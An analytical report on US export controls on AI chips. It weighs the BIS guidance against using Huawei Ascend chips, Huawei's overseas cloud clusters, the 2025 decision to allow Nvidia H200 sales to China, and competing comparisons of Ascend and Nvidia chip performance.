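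By late 2026 the question had become a practical one. In September Huawei's cloud division said it would rent out Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and in other countries from 30 November. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) describes a system of 1,024 chips, the same size as the machine Huawei had exhibited in July. The foreign service opened on schedule, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

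An opening date does not show how many customers there are or where the chips are. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026), which summarises an article in *The Register*, reports strong demand in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates. In June, Huawei was also looking at Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026).

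At least one cluster for foreign customers is in China itself, in the southern port of Shantou, next to a landing station for undersea cables. It cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) and began operating in November. Foreign users send their data there and receive the model's output. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), relaying the *South China Morning Post*, calls this "token export". The cluster uses the 950DT, so Huawei has evidently delivered at least some of those chips.

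Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia wants one of the 1,024-chip systems. The guidance almost certainly covers the 950, although it is not one of the three named chips. The 950's TPP of 8,000 is well above 4,800, and its designer is a Chinese company on the Entity List. If SMIC makes the 950, as Epoch AI believes, it raises the same questions about design files and factory machines as the 910C. The company could ask Huawei for proof of the American licences, but Huawei is unlikely to have any.

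If the company buys the system and installs it in Malaysia, it will be buying, storing and using the chips, all of which GP10 names. The US government cannot easily arrest a Malaysian executive in Malaysia, but Crowell & Moring point out that BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against American security or foreign policy interests, even if the company has broken no US law. A listed company that also runs Nvidia chips could lose its supply of them. The November 2026 rule makes this threat more immediate, because BIS will now examine most Malaysian buyers of American chips anyway.

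Renting is harder to judge. The company would never own or hold the chips, and the guidance does not mention cloud services. The company could argue that it was buying computing as a service and that only Huawei was using the hardware. BIS could reply that running a model on a chip counts as using the chip, wherever it is located.

The older controls on American chips did not cover remote access because they applied to shipments. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, called them "physical export controls" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). GP10 lists use as a separate offence, so a similar gap may not protect customers of Huawei's cloud.

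The legal argument is the same if the chips are in Shantou, but enforcement would be much harder because no hardware crosses a border and BIS would have to learn from other sources who the customers were. This may be part of the arrangement's appeal to Huawei and its partners. A small company with no American suppliers would risk little by using it, while a multinational bank or telecoms operator would probably stay away.

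### Enforcement since May 2025

BIS does not appear to have penalised anyone for using an Ascend chip, withdrawn the guidance, or added the 950 to the list of named chips, although the roadmap made that addition an obvious step. It has also kept the guidance's legal basis. Its November 2026 rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide, but Morrison Foerster note that it preserved the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

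The known penalties concern companies that supplied China's chip industry. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over about $72 million in shipments to Huawei between 2020 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, describes a surge of cases at the start of 2026, almost all about sales to SMIC.

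BIS has also shown it will relax GP10 when strict application would be disruptive. When it reminded exporters of their licensing duties in May 2026, some data centres had already obtained chips without the required licences. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS let "bona fide operators" among them keep using and servicing the chips "until further notice", which seems to exempt them from GP10. The relief applied to operators that otherwise complied with the rules, so a data centre that knowingly bought Ascends could hardly rely on it.

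The lack of penalties has several possible explanations. Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers in China, so there may be very few Ascends abroad whose use BIS could penalize. The warning may have deterred potential buyers, or BIS may not want another dispute with Beijing during a trade truce. Outsiders cannot easily tell these explanations apart, so the scarcity of Ascends abroad is poor evidence that the guidance works.

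The guidance is addressed to everyone abroad, so read literally it covers users in China too. It has not stopped major users there. Huawei says it has deployed many supernodes, which use the 910C, one of the chips the guidance names.

### What the guidance reveals about Huawei

The guidance contains no test results, production figures or comparison with Nvidia. Its only technical judgement is that certain Ascend chips meet the parameters of 3A090, which a chip can do with less than a third of the H200's TPP. BIS was answering a legal question about how the chips were made, and a chip made without a required licence would be unlawful however well it performed.

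Both sides in the dispute over Nvidia sales can still cite the guidance. Opponents of sales can point to the first step of its legal reasoning, where BIS says that advanced Chinese chips probably depend on American software or on machines derived from American technology. This fits their view that Huawei is far from independent and that controls on chipmaking equipment can hold it back. But the test under the foreign direct product rule is only whether certain American technology was involved, not how much Huawei needed or how soon Chinese suppliers could replace it. SMIC can also keep using the machines it already owns after the US government stops the sale of new ones.

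Supporters of sales can argue that BIS would have had little reason to issue the warning if it expected nobody to want Chinese chips. Lichtenbaum says that BIS wanted to deter American and foreign companies from choosing them over American designs. On the day it issued the warning, BIS also announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted sales of American chips to dozens of countries. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* links the timing to Nvidia's worry that such restrictions would let Chinese suppliers fill the gap.

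The guidance is decent evidence that officials took Ascend seriously as a future competitor abroad. It is much weaker evidence that they were right, because a government can easily issue a warning long before a threat is real. It also predates the roadmap, so it cannot reflect any official judgement of the 950, 960 or 970.

### Barring Ascend while licensing Nvidia

The administration had stopped sales of the H20 to China a month before BIS published the guidance. BIS was now warning companies everywhere, including in China, against using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese substitute. Together, the two measures were a coherent attempt to limit the computing power available to China, though BIS had no realistic way to enforce the guidance.

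Since the reversal on the H20 in July 2025 and the approval of the H200 that December, BIS can license the sale of an H200 to a Chinese company that would risk a violation by using an Ascend 950, a chip with about half the TPP. This is legally consistent because the rules depend on whether BIS has authorised a particular chip. It can approve an American chip after reviewing the buyer and still refuse to excuse the use of a Chinese chip whose production it never approved.

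The two measures support each other if the government mainly wants customers everywhere to stay on American technology, because one makes Nvidia's chips easier to get and the other makes Huawei's riskier to use. If it mainly wants to limit China's computing power, they fit badly. H200 sales would add to that power, while keeping Ascends out of other countries does not reduce the number in China and could increase it, because Huawei can sell at home any chip it cannot sell abroad. For now that effect must be small, because Huawei is already putting Chinese customers first.

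Someone who opposes H200 sales could still support the guidance by arguing that foreign revenue would help Huawei pay for its next chips. But the November 2026 rule on remote access also complicates the market-share argument. The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which gives them another reason to use the Ascend chips that the US government has warned them about. Tencent president Martin Lau expects the rule to hurt China's AI industry in the short term and speed up the development of Chinese alternatives, according to ServerNews.

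## How US officials and Nvidia cited Huawei's progress in favour of sales

On 18 September 2025, the day Huawei published the roadmap, David Sacks wrote on social media, "It's time for Washington to update its assumptions with regard to export controls." According to Inside Trade's *White House adviser* (2025), Sacks added that American companies must be able to sell "the American technology stack" abroad, subject to security requirements. The stack is the chips and the software that developers use on them.

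Huawei's roadmap and an order from China's internet regulator that week could both support this argument. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported on 17 September that the regulator had told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within US limits, and several companies had expected to buy tens of thousands. Both events suggested that China had alternatives of its own and was not desperate for Nvidia's chips, contrary to what American policy may have assumed.

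Neither the roadmap nor Beijing's order shows that Huawei had caught up. The roadmap was only a plan. The order reportedly followed a review in which regulators asked Huawei, Alibaba and others how their chips compared with Nvidia's. Bishop (2025) quotes the *Financial Times*, whose unnamed source said the regulators found Chinese chips comparable to or better than the Nvidia products that US rules allowed. That standard was easy to meet, since Huawei's 910C is several times as powerful as Nvidia's H20. A government that wants its own chip industry might also block imports that are better than domestic chips.

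Sacks had been making much the same case for months using different evidence. In May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Sacks cited the short-lived Malaysian plan to use Ascend servers as a reason to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. In June, TechSpot reported, Sacks put China only two years behind in chip design. In July, Sacks cited competition from Huawei to defend the reversal on the H20. Sacks may have had a settled and correct view that Huawei was improving quickly, but that view was not based on the roadmap, which Huawei published in September.

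Evidence of Huawei's progress bore more directly on Howard Lutnick's aim of staying "one step ahead of what they can build". The research firm Rhodium Group distinguishes "sliding-scale" controls, under which the limit rises as China's own chips improve, from "freeze-in-place" controls, which keep the limit where it is. Under a sliding scale, a higher estimate of Huawei's abilities is itself a reason to sell China a better chip. If officials took the 910C as the best chip China could build, the H200 was the natural next step even without considering Huawei's roadmap, because it was about a quarter faster than the 910C, while the H20 was well behind.

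### The reported reasons for the H200 decision

Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), published a day after the announcement, gives the fullest account of why Trump approved H200 sales to China. It relies on one anonymous source familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump concluded that the sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance.

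Officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to China to exporting everything, to flood the market and overwhelm Huawei. Trump chose a policy in between, allowing H200 sales to China but keeping the newest chips for American customers. An earlier version of the story, *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), adds that American buyers would get new chips 18 months before Chinese buyers, and that officials expected the H200 to draw Chinese developers towards American technology and away from Huawei's. The decision came after weeks of discussion and days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump privately.

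Two findings about Huawei supported the decision:

- Officials found that the CloudMatrix 384, built from 910Cs, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 chips of the newer Blackwell generation.
- They concluded that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. In June, the US estimate for all Ascend chips in 2025 had been just 200,000.

Both findings concern a chip that was already on sale. The account does not mention the 950, 960 or 970. The roadmap would have added little to a claim that Huawei had already caught up, because the first new chip to match the H200's TPP, the 960, was not due until late 2027. The roadmap also does not fit well with the production forecast, since officials expected Huawei to make enormous numbers of an older chip just as it planned to introduce a replacement, the 950, in early 2026.

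The account is reasonably good evidence of what officials believed, because it matches the policy they adopted and what Sacks had said in public. A news report carried by LexisNexis also quotes a person familiar with the matter, who said officials thought that sending China no chips would help Huawei sell its own. But that could be the same person.

The account is much weaker as evidence about Huawei itself. The assessment is unpublished, and "performed as well" could mean that engineers ran the same model on both machines or that someone compared specification sheets. A person close to the decision might also want the decision to look well founded. The production forecast is at least ten times the June figure, though for a later year, and the account doesn't explain the increase. Even with deliberately "very aggressive" assumptions, McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations analysis allowed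 for only two million Huawei AI chips in 2026.

Later coverage overstated Bloomberg's sourcing. Bloomberg cited one source, but Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* attributes the account to "sources speaking to Bloomberg", and Lee and Kuo, in *Huawei's chip breakthrough prompts US to relax AI export controls*, write that Bloomberg cited "multiple sources". White House spokesman Kush Desai said on the record that the administration wanted "the dominance of the American tech stack" without compromising national security. His statement did not confirm the findings or mention Huawei.

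### Comparing the CloudMatrix 384 with the NVL72

The makers' specifications allow a rough check of the first finding. TechRadar lists the CloudMatrix 384 at 300 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second) on 16-bit numbers, without the sparsity shortcut. Nvidia's specifications put the NVL72 at about 180 petaflops on the same basis. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025), Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's machine draws about 560 kilowatts and Nvidia's 145.

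| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Huawei's figure relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Total 16-bit speed | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 times |
| Speed per chip | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 0.3 times |
| Power use | 560 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts | 3.9 times |
| Speed per kilowatt | 0.54 petaflops | 1.24 petaflops | 0.4 times |

On paper, officials could have made a stronger claim, since Huawei's machine is faster in total than Nvidia's NVL72. But it uses more than five times as many chips, each less than a third as fast. To match the NVL72's 180 petaflops, Huawei would need about 230 Ascend chips and more than twice the electricity.

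Comparing the systems on 16-bit numbers also favours Huawei. Blackwell chips are twice as fast on 8-bit floating-point numbers as on 16-bit ones, which brings the NVL72 to about 360 petaflops. The 910C does not support the 8-bit format, which Huawei is adding with the 950. A developer whose model works well at 8 bits could therefore get more out of Nvidia's machine. All these speeds are theoretical peaks.

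The comparison is still meaningful for a Chinese company that can get a CloudMatrix, because the company needs a machine that can train or run a large model, and the number of chips inside may not matter much. Electricity is also unlikely to be a serious obstacle. Patel and colleagues wrote that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints", so the extra consumption raises running costs but doesn't limit how much computing China can do.

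Chip supply limits China's total computing power, and each CloudMatrix uses 384 chips. At the June estimate of 200,000 chips a year, Huawei could fill about 520 machines. If "a few million" means three million, it could fill about 7,800. That total would differ by a factor of 15 between the two cases, even though each machine would perform the same.

The argument that H200 sales carry little risk depends far more on the forecast of Huawei's production than on how well a CloudMatrix performs. If Huawei supplied three million 910Cs in a year, they would have about as much processing power as 2.4 million H200s, and selling China a million H200s would add roughly 40%. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Those would equal about 480,000 H200s, so the same sales would triple the total processing power.

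The comparison with the NVL72 also fits poorly with the policy it was used to support. Trump was deciding whether to allow sales of the H200, and the NVL72 contains the Blackwell chips he chose to withhold. If Huawei could already give Chinese companies everything that Blackwell offers, withholding Blackwell would achieve little, and those companies would seem to have little reason to want the older H200. The policy makes more sense if officials privately accepted that Huawei could match Nvidia's best machine but could not make enough of its own. But in that case H200s would add computing power that China could not get elsewhere, and selling them would carry more risk than the official reasoning implied.

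### Moolenaar's reply

On 12 December 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about the Bloomberg report (House Select Committee on China, 2025). Moolenaar accepts that one CloudMatrix 384 outperforms one NVL72, but objects that it needs more than five times as many chips and that the comparison leaves out aggregate compute, which he calls "the single most decisive factor" in advanced AI. He argues that China is far behind by that measure.

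Moolenaar also questions whether the 910C shows what China can make. He cites an October 2025 finding by TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, that the 910C's critical components came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. This is his best point against the production forecast. If foreign factories made the key parts of the 910Cs that officials had assessed, the quality of those chips is poor evidence that Chinese factories could make millions more. He also cites a November *Wall Street Journal* report that China's government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first.

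Some of the letter's other evidence is poor. Moolenaar writes that Huawei announced its "next design", the 910D, in July 2025, and that this chip is a step backward from the 910C. He calls this a "tacit admission" that Chinese factories could not reproduce the 910C at scale. He cites an article on AInvest.com, an investment website, under a headline about the "strategic challenge" that Huawei's AI business poses to Nvidia's dominance. BIS had already named the 910D in its guidance that May, and the chip does not appear in the September roadmap.

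Moolenaar's conclusion is defensible, but he chose the wrong chip to support it. He could have made the same argument from the roadmap itself, as McGuire does in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis. McGuire suggests that the step down from the 910C to the 950 may mean SMIC and other Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful chips in quantity.

American officials were making larger claims about how Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's than Huawei's own leaders were. Moolenaar says Huawei "has been quick to argue" that the 910C is a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips, but he supports this with another poorly matched footnote. It cites a June 2025 Reuters story whose headline reported Huawei's chief executive as saying the US was exaggerating the company's achievements. TechSpot likewise reported that Huawei's founder had admitted its chips were a generation behind.

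The letter also overstates the H200's advantage. Moolenaar warns of chips "generations beyond" what China can make, but the H200 has only about a quarter more processing power than the 910C. The phrase is easier to defend if the 910C's foreign parts mean it doesn't count as Chinese-made. Even then, Moolenaar doesn't account for the parts Huawei already had. He says TSMC made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. If these were the pieces of silicon used in Ascends, with two in each 910C, Huawei had enough for up to 1.5 million 910Cs and could have kept assembling them for some time after the supply stopped.

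None of this weakens the argument about aggregate compute, which needs only the chip counts and a realistic production figure. Moolenaar asked Lutnick's department for a briefing on "the evidence and analysis underlying the H200 decision" by 15 January 2026. The request was sensible because only the analysis could show how officials had tested the CloudMatrix and arrived at a figure of a few million chips. But the administration formally approved the sales on 13 January, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and BIS issued its rule on 15 January, so even a briefing that met the deadline could have come too late to influence the policy.

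### Jensen Huang on Huawei

Huang argued for sales well before Huawei announced the roadmap. On an earnings call on 28 May 2025, after the administration had stopped sales of the H20, he said that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to US industry". He argued that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position" (AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

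Huang's position did not change in September. When reporters in London asked him about Beijing's order on 17 September, he said that the two governments "have larger agendas to work out" (Reuters, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia caught in 'larger agendas' of US-China clash*, 2025). The following week, after the roadmap became public, he again asked Washington to let Nvidia "compete" in China (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls*, 2025). In early December, while officials were weighing the H200 decision, he told reporters he did not know whether China would accept the chip (Transport Topics, *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*).

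A year later, Huang named Huawei directly. In prepared remarks for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he argued that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. He wrote that America must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", the generation of mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading equipment supplier. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes the remarks.

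Officials reportedly thought the H200 sales were safe because Huawei could already match Nvidia, whereas Huang was warning about what Huawei might become if it had the Chinese market to itself. According to AsiaOne's summary, he said that restrictions give Huawei an opening to "potentially develop" competing products. Someone who believes Huawei is well behind today can share his worry, but cannot also argue that the H200 adds little to China's computing power because Huawei is already strong.

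Huang's statements also have a commercial purpose, because a strong Huawei helps Nvidia argue in Washington for access to China. The Straits Times column *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) says that self-interest used to explain his advocacy easily, "with billions of dollars at stake". Most of that money depends on future sales. Nvidia reported that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, a tiny fraction of the market Huang had described.

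His financial interest means that his judgement of Huawei needs support from someone with less to gain. He may still be right, and Nvidia probably knows more than most about what Chinese customers want and which rival chips they are testing. But the statements quoted here contain no speeds, production figures or test results that an outsider could check.

Huang's statements about chip diversion are a further reason for caution. In March 2025 he reportedly told Congress there was no evidence that anyone had diverted Nvidia's chips to China. On 1 December 2026, according to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, Huang admitted under oath that some chips had been diverted (Deutscher, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*, 2026). *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Senator Elizabeth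 Warren accused him two days later of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China. The admission alone does not establish that he lied, because he may have learned more in the meantime, but his earlier denial suited Nvidia.

Nvidia and US officials cited Huawei's progress to argue that export controls were not holding China back as intended. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Bloomberg reported that officials had considered the performance of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system built from Ascend chips, when weighing the security risk of those sales.

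Huang did not mention Huawei in his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The second principle covers the quantity of chips as well as their quality, and Moolenaar had opposed the H200 sales on that ground a year earlier.

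## How export-control advocates used the published specifications

The officials who approved H200 sales had studied the 910C, a chip Huawei was already selling. Later in December 2025, McGuire responded with an analysis of the chips Huawei planned to release. It makes the fullest use of the roadmap to argue against sales. McGuire had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department before joining the Council on Foreign Relations.

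### McGuire's method and findings

For the first half of each year from 2023 to 2029, McGuire picked the best AI chip that each company sold or had said it expected to sell. He plotted the chips' total processing performance (TPP) on one graph and their memory bandwidth on another. He took the data for Huawei's future chips from the September roadmap, and for Nvidia's largely from a roadmap Jensen Huang had presented in March 2025. The method is simple and treats both companies alike. Because it uses numbers Huawei published, Huawei's defenders can't easily dismiss an unflattering result as American bias.

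Two of the findings bear directly on the H200:

- No Huawei chip would have a higher TPP or memory bandwidth than the H200 until the Ascend 960, then due in the fourth quarter of 2027. McGuire expected the 960 to be widely available only in 2028.
- The 950 chips due in 2026 would have a lower TPP than the 910C. McGuire concluded that the capabilities of Huawei's best chips were declining.

McGuire also forecast that Nvidia's best chip, about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

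The finding of a decline depends partly on when the 910C leaves the market. McGuire assumes that Huawei makes equal numbers of 910Cs and 950s in 2026 and only 950s in 2027. If the 910C is still on sale in 2026, it is still Huawei's best chip by TPP, and the company's line on the graph should stay flat that year and fall only in 2027.

### The sums behind the comparison

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by bit length, and the table shows how the five scores arise.

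| Chip | Starting figure | Sum | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | The H200 has "over six times" its processing power | 15,800 ÷ 6 | Below 2,640 | 4.0 TB a second |
| H200 | 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits | 989.5 × 16 | 15,800 | 4.8 TB a second |
| Ascend 910C | 384 chips deliver 300,000 trillion at 16 bits, or 781 trillion each | 781 × 16 | 12,500 | 3.2 TB a second |
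| Ascend 950 | 1,000 trillion at 8 bits | 1,000 × 8 | 8,000 | 1.6 (950PR) or 4.0 (950DT) TB a second |
| Ascend 960 | 2,000 trillion at 8 bits | 2,000 × 8 | 16,000 | 8 to 9.6 TB a second |

The H20 ratio comes from McGuire, and the Ascend chip speeds come from Xu's speech. The 910C's bandwidth comes from *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* in Tom's Hardware.

Other sources put the 910C's TPP score close to 12,500. McGuire's comparison with the H200 gives about 12,700. Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair* gives a reported speed of 800 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which works out to a score of 12,800. Engineers at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that each 910C processed 6,688 tokens a second, or 4.45 for every trillion operations a second of peak speed. The peak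 must therefore be about 1,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a score of about 12,000.

The arithmetic supports McGuire's claim about the H200, but the 960's planned TPP is only about 1% higher than the H200's, and Xu gave the 960's speed as a round number. If the finished chip performs 1,970 trillion operations a second instead of 2,000, it will score slightly below the H200. The 960 should still have much more memory bandwidth, at least 8 terabytes a second against the H200's 4.8.

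### Is the 950 a step back?

The 950's TPP score is more than a third below the 910C's. But TPP doesn't show which number formats a chip supports, and the two chips differ considerably on this.

AI chips use both integers and floating-point numbers. An 8-bit integer format has 256 evenly spaced values. An 8-bit floating-point format uses some of its bits for an exponent, as in scientific notation, so it can represent both very small and fairly large values. This range is especially useful in training, where values in the same calculation can differ enormously in size. The 910C supports 8-bit integers but has no built-in support for 8-bit or 4-bit floating point. Huawei is adding both with the 950.

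| Number format | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 781 | About 500, if half its 8-bit speed | 989.5 |
| 8-bit integer | About 1,500 | Not given in Xu's speech | 1,979 |
| 8-bit floating point | No built-in support | 1,000 | 1,979 |
| 4-bit floating point | No built-in support | 2,000 | No built-in support |

The 950 is faster than the 910C at 8-bit work only in floating point. Speeds here and in the table are in trillions of operations per second. A developer who wants to train a model in 8-bit floating point has to use 16-bit numbers on the 910C, which runs them at 781. The 950 would do the same job at 1,000, or 28% faster. A developer who needs 16-bit precision throughout would probably find the 950 about a third slower. If a finished model runs well on 8-bit integers, the 910C's speed of 1,500 exceeds anything the 950 offers at 8 bits.

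Huawei's own forecasts allow a more direct comparison. Xu said that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would train models 17 times as fast as the existing machine, which has 384 of the 910C chips, and that its inference performance would be 26.5 times as high with the help of the 4-bit format. The new machine has 21.3 times as many chips, so in a machine of that size each of the newer 950DT chips would do about 80% as much training work as a 910C and about 124% as much inference. Some of the loss in training may come from coordinating thousands more chips.

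McGuire's other measure is memory bandwidth. The 950PR has half the 910C's bandwidth, while the 950DT has 25% more, so by this measure Huawei's best chip improves by the end of 2026.

McGuire correctly writes that the 950 has a lower TPP, but he overstates the case in concluding that it "will actually be worse than its best chip today", since the 950 should be better at running many models. His explanation for the lower score, trouble in Chinese factories, is better supported. He adds that TSMC may have made most or even all of the 910B and 910C chips, and Epoch AI's sizes for the 910C and 950 are consistent with this. The 910C has about 1,330 square millimetres of processor silicon and the 950 about 800, so both get roughly 10 points of TPP from each square millimetre. The 950 scores lower because Huawei put 40% less silicon into each chip, probably to limit defects, rather than because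 its design got worse.

### The H200 and the earlier date for the 960

McGuire wrote that Huawei would be unable to make a chip more powerful than the H200 "for two years", which was an accurate reading of the roadmap in December 2025. Nine months later, Huawei moved the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027. If it keeps to that date, the wait will have been about 15 months.

Moving the release from the end of 2027 to the first quarter, three quarters earlier, makes the chip appear a full year earlier in McGuire's graphs, in 2027 rather than 2028, because he looks only at the first half of each year. Huawei's apparent slump would then last a year at most.

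But the 960 is not yet on sale. A year after McGuire published the analysis, Huawei still sells no chip that beats the H200 on either of his measures. If the 960DT arrives on time, it will be about three years newer than the H200, which Nvidia released in March 2024 according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. Complete 960 systems are not due until the second half of 2027.

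McGuire's claim also applies only to Huawei, although people in this dispute often treat the company as a stand-in for China. In November 2026 the Chinese chip designer Iluvatar CoreX reported that its Tiangai 300 beat the H200 on selected benchmark measures, according to Digitimes' *News tagged Ascend* (2026). Benchmarks chosen by the company itself are weak evidence, but another Chinese company could pass the H200 before Huawei does.

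### Where the 60% figure comes from

All the speeds given so far are theoretical peaks. McGuire's main evidence about performance in practice is a finding, which he attributes to DeepSeek researchers, that the 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. The H100 is the H200's predecessor and has the same processing power. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper about adapting Ascend chips to high-precision arithmetic, gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second.

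The finding spread through news reports in early 2025. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* attributes it to tests by DeepSeek. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei’s Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100’s Inference* traces that report, and another by Wccftech, to the Chinese outlet AGI Hunt. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* identifies the original as an article on AGI Hunt's WeChat account. It also words the finding more cautiously, saying the 910C can reach "up to 60 percent" of the H100's performance.

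The 60% figure is a second-hand report of a DeepSeek test. Tom's Hardware doesn't say which model DeepSeek ran, how long the prompts were, what number format it used or how many tokens per second each chip produced. It does say that programmers could improve on 60% by tuning the chip's basic routines by hand.

McGuire words the finding in three ways. One passage puts the 910C at 60% of the H100's performance. Another calls the H100 "60 percent better", which would put the 910C at 62.5%, a trivial difference. The more important difference is in an appendix, which puts the 910C at 60% of the H200's performance. This slip makes Huawei look better than the original finding does, because the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100. On work limited by memory bandwidth, a chip that reaches 60% of an H100's performance would reach only about 42% of an H200's.

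A more serious problem is that McGuire uses the 60% figure to support his claim that the H200 is "far better at AI training" than anything else available in China. The news reports are about inference, so the figure is not evidence for that claim. He may still be right, because Tom's Hardware describes long-term reliability in training as a critical weakness of Chinese chips, and DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Ascends.

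If the figure is roughly correct, it also supports McGuire's conclusion that published specifications make the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips look smaller than real tests would. On paper, the 910C has about 80% of the H100's processing power and 96% of its memory bandwidth, so a result of 60% is lower than both specifications would suggest.

### Later results from Ascend chips

Huawei's engineers got much better results a few months later. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1 model on a CloudMatrix 384 in June 2025 and compared its speed with figures for DeepSeek's own service, which used the H800, a less capable version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market.

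| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Writing the answer | 1,943 | 1,850 |

By these figures, a 910C did slightly more work than an H800 when writing answers and 66% more when reading prompts. The H800's figure for reading excludes text that the system had already processed and stored. To get the most from the 910C, the team converted R1 from 8-bit floating point to 8-bit integers, and reported that the converted version was about as accurate as DeepSeek's official one across 16 benchmarks. The 910C's lack of 8-bit floating point therefore need not be a serious handicap for running a trained model.

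The comparison has limits. Huawei's staff tuned the company's own software on its own machine, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek was serving customers whose requests varied. The result for writing answers allowed up to 50 milliseconds per token, or about 20 tokens a second for each user. When the team cut the limit to 15 milliseconds, each chip's output fell from 1,943 tokens a second to 538.

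Still, the paper names the model and describes the setup in detail, so its result is better documented than the 60% figure. Both results could be accurate, since a chip could reach 60% of an H100's performance in an early test and do far better after Huawei's engineers had rewritten the software for one model and spread the work over a large machine. An ordinary customer probably gets performance somewhere between the two.

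The evidence on training is thinner but has also improved since the R2 failure. The Shenzhen city government says a Huawei-led team used at least 1,000 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek models with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the *South China Morning Post*, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models*. Post-training refines a model after its main training run and usually takes much less computing. A harder test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the core hardware for training its V5 model, according to Digitimes.

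Even the roadmap's specifications can be too high. Huawei had promised 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second for the 950PR, but the Atlas 350, a card it built around that chip, has 112 gigabytes and 1.4 terabytes a second, according to TrendForce. The card also draws 600 watts, about one and a half times as much as an H20, and has only about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth.

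### The comparison in Congress

McGuire had told Congress about the gap before the H200 decision and before he published the full analysis. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 20 November 2025, McGuire (2025) said that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best. The hearing was about chipmaking machines, and he argued for tighter limits on them. He reasoned that the United States can withhold AI chips from China only as long as China cannot make equivalent chips.

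The full House Foreign Affairs Committee discussed H200 sales to China on 14 January 2026, the day before the new export rule came into force. Witnesses and lawmakers criticized the decision to allow the sales and urged the administration to reverse it, while the White House's top technology adviser defended it, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

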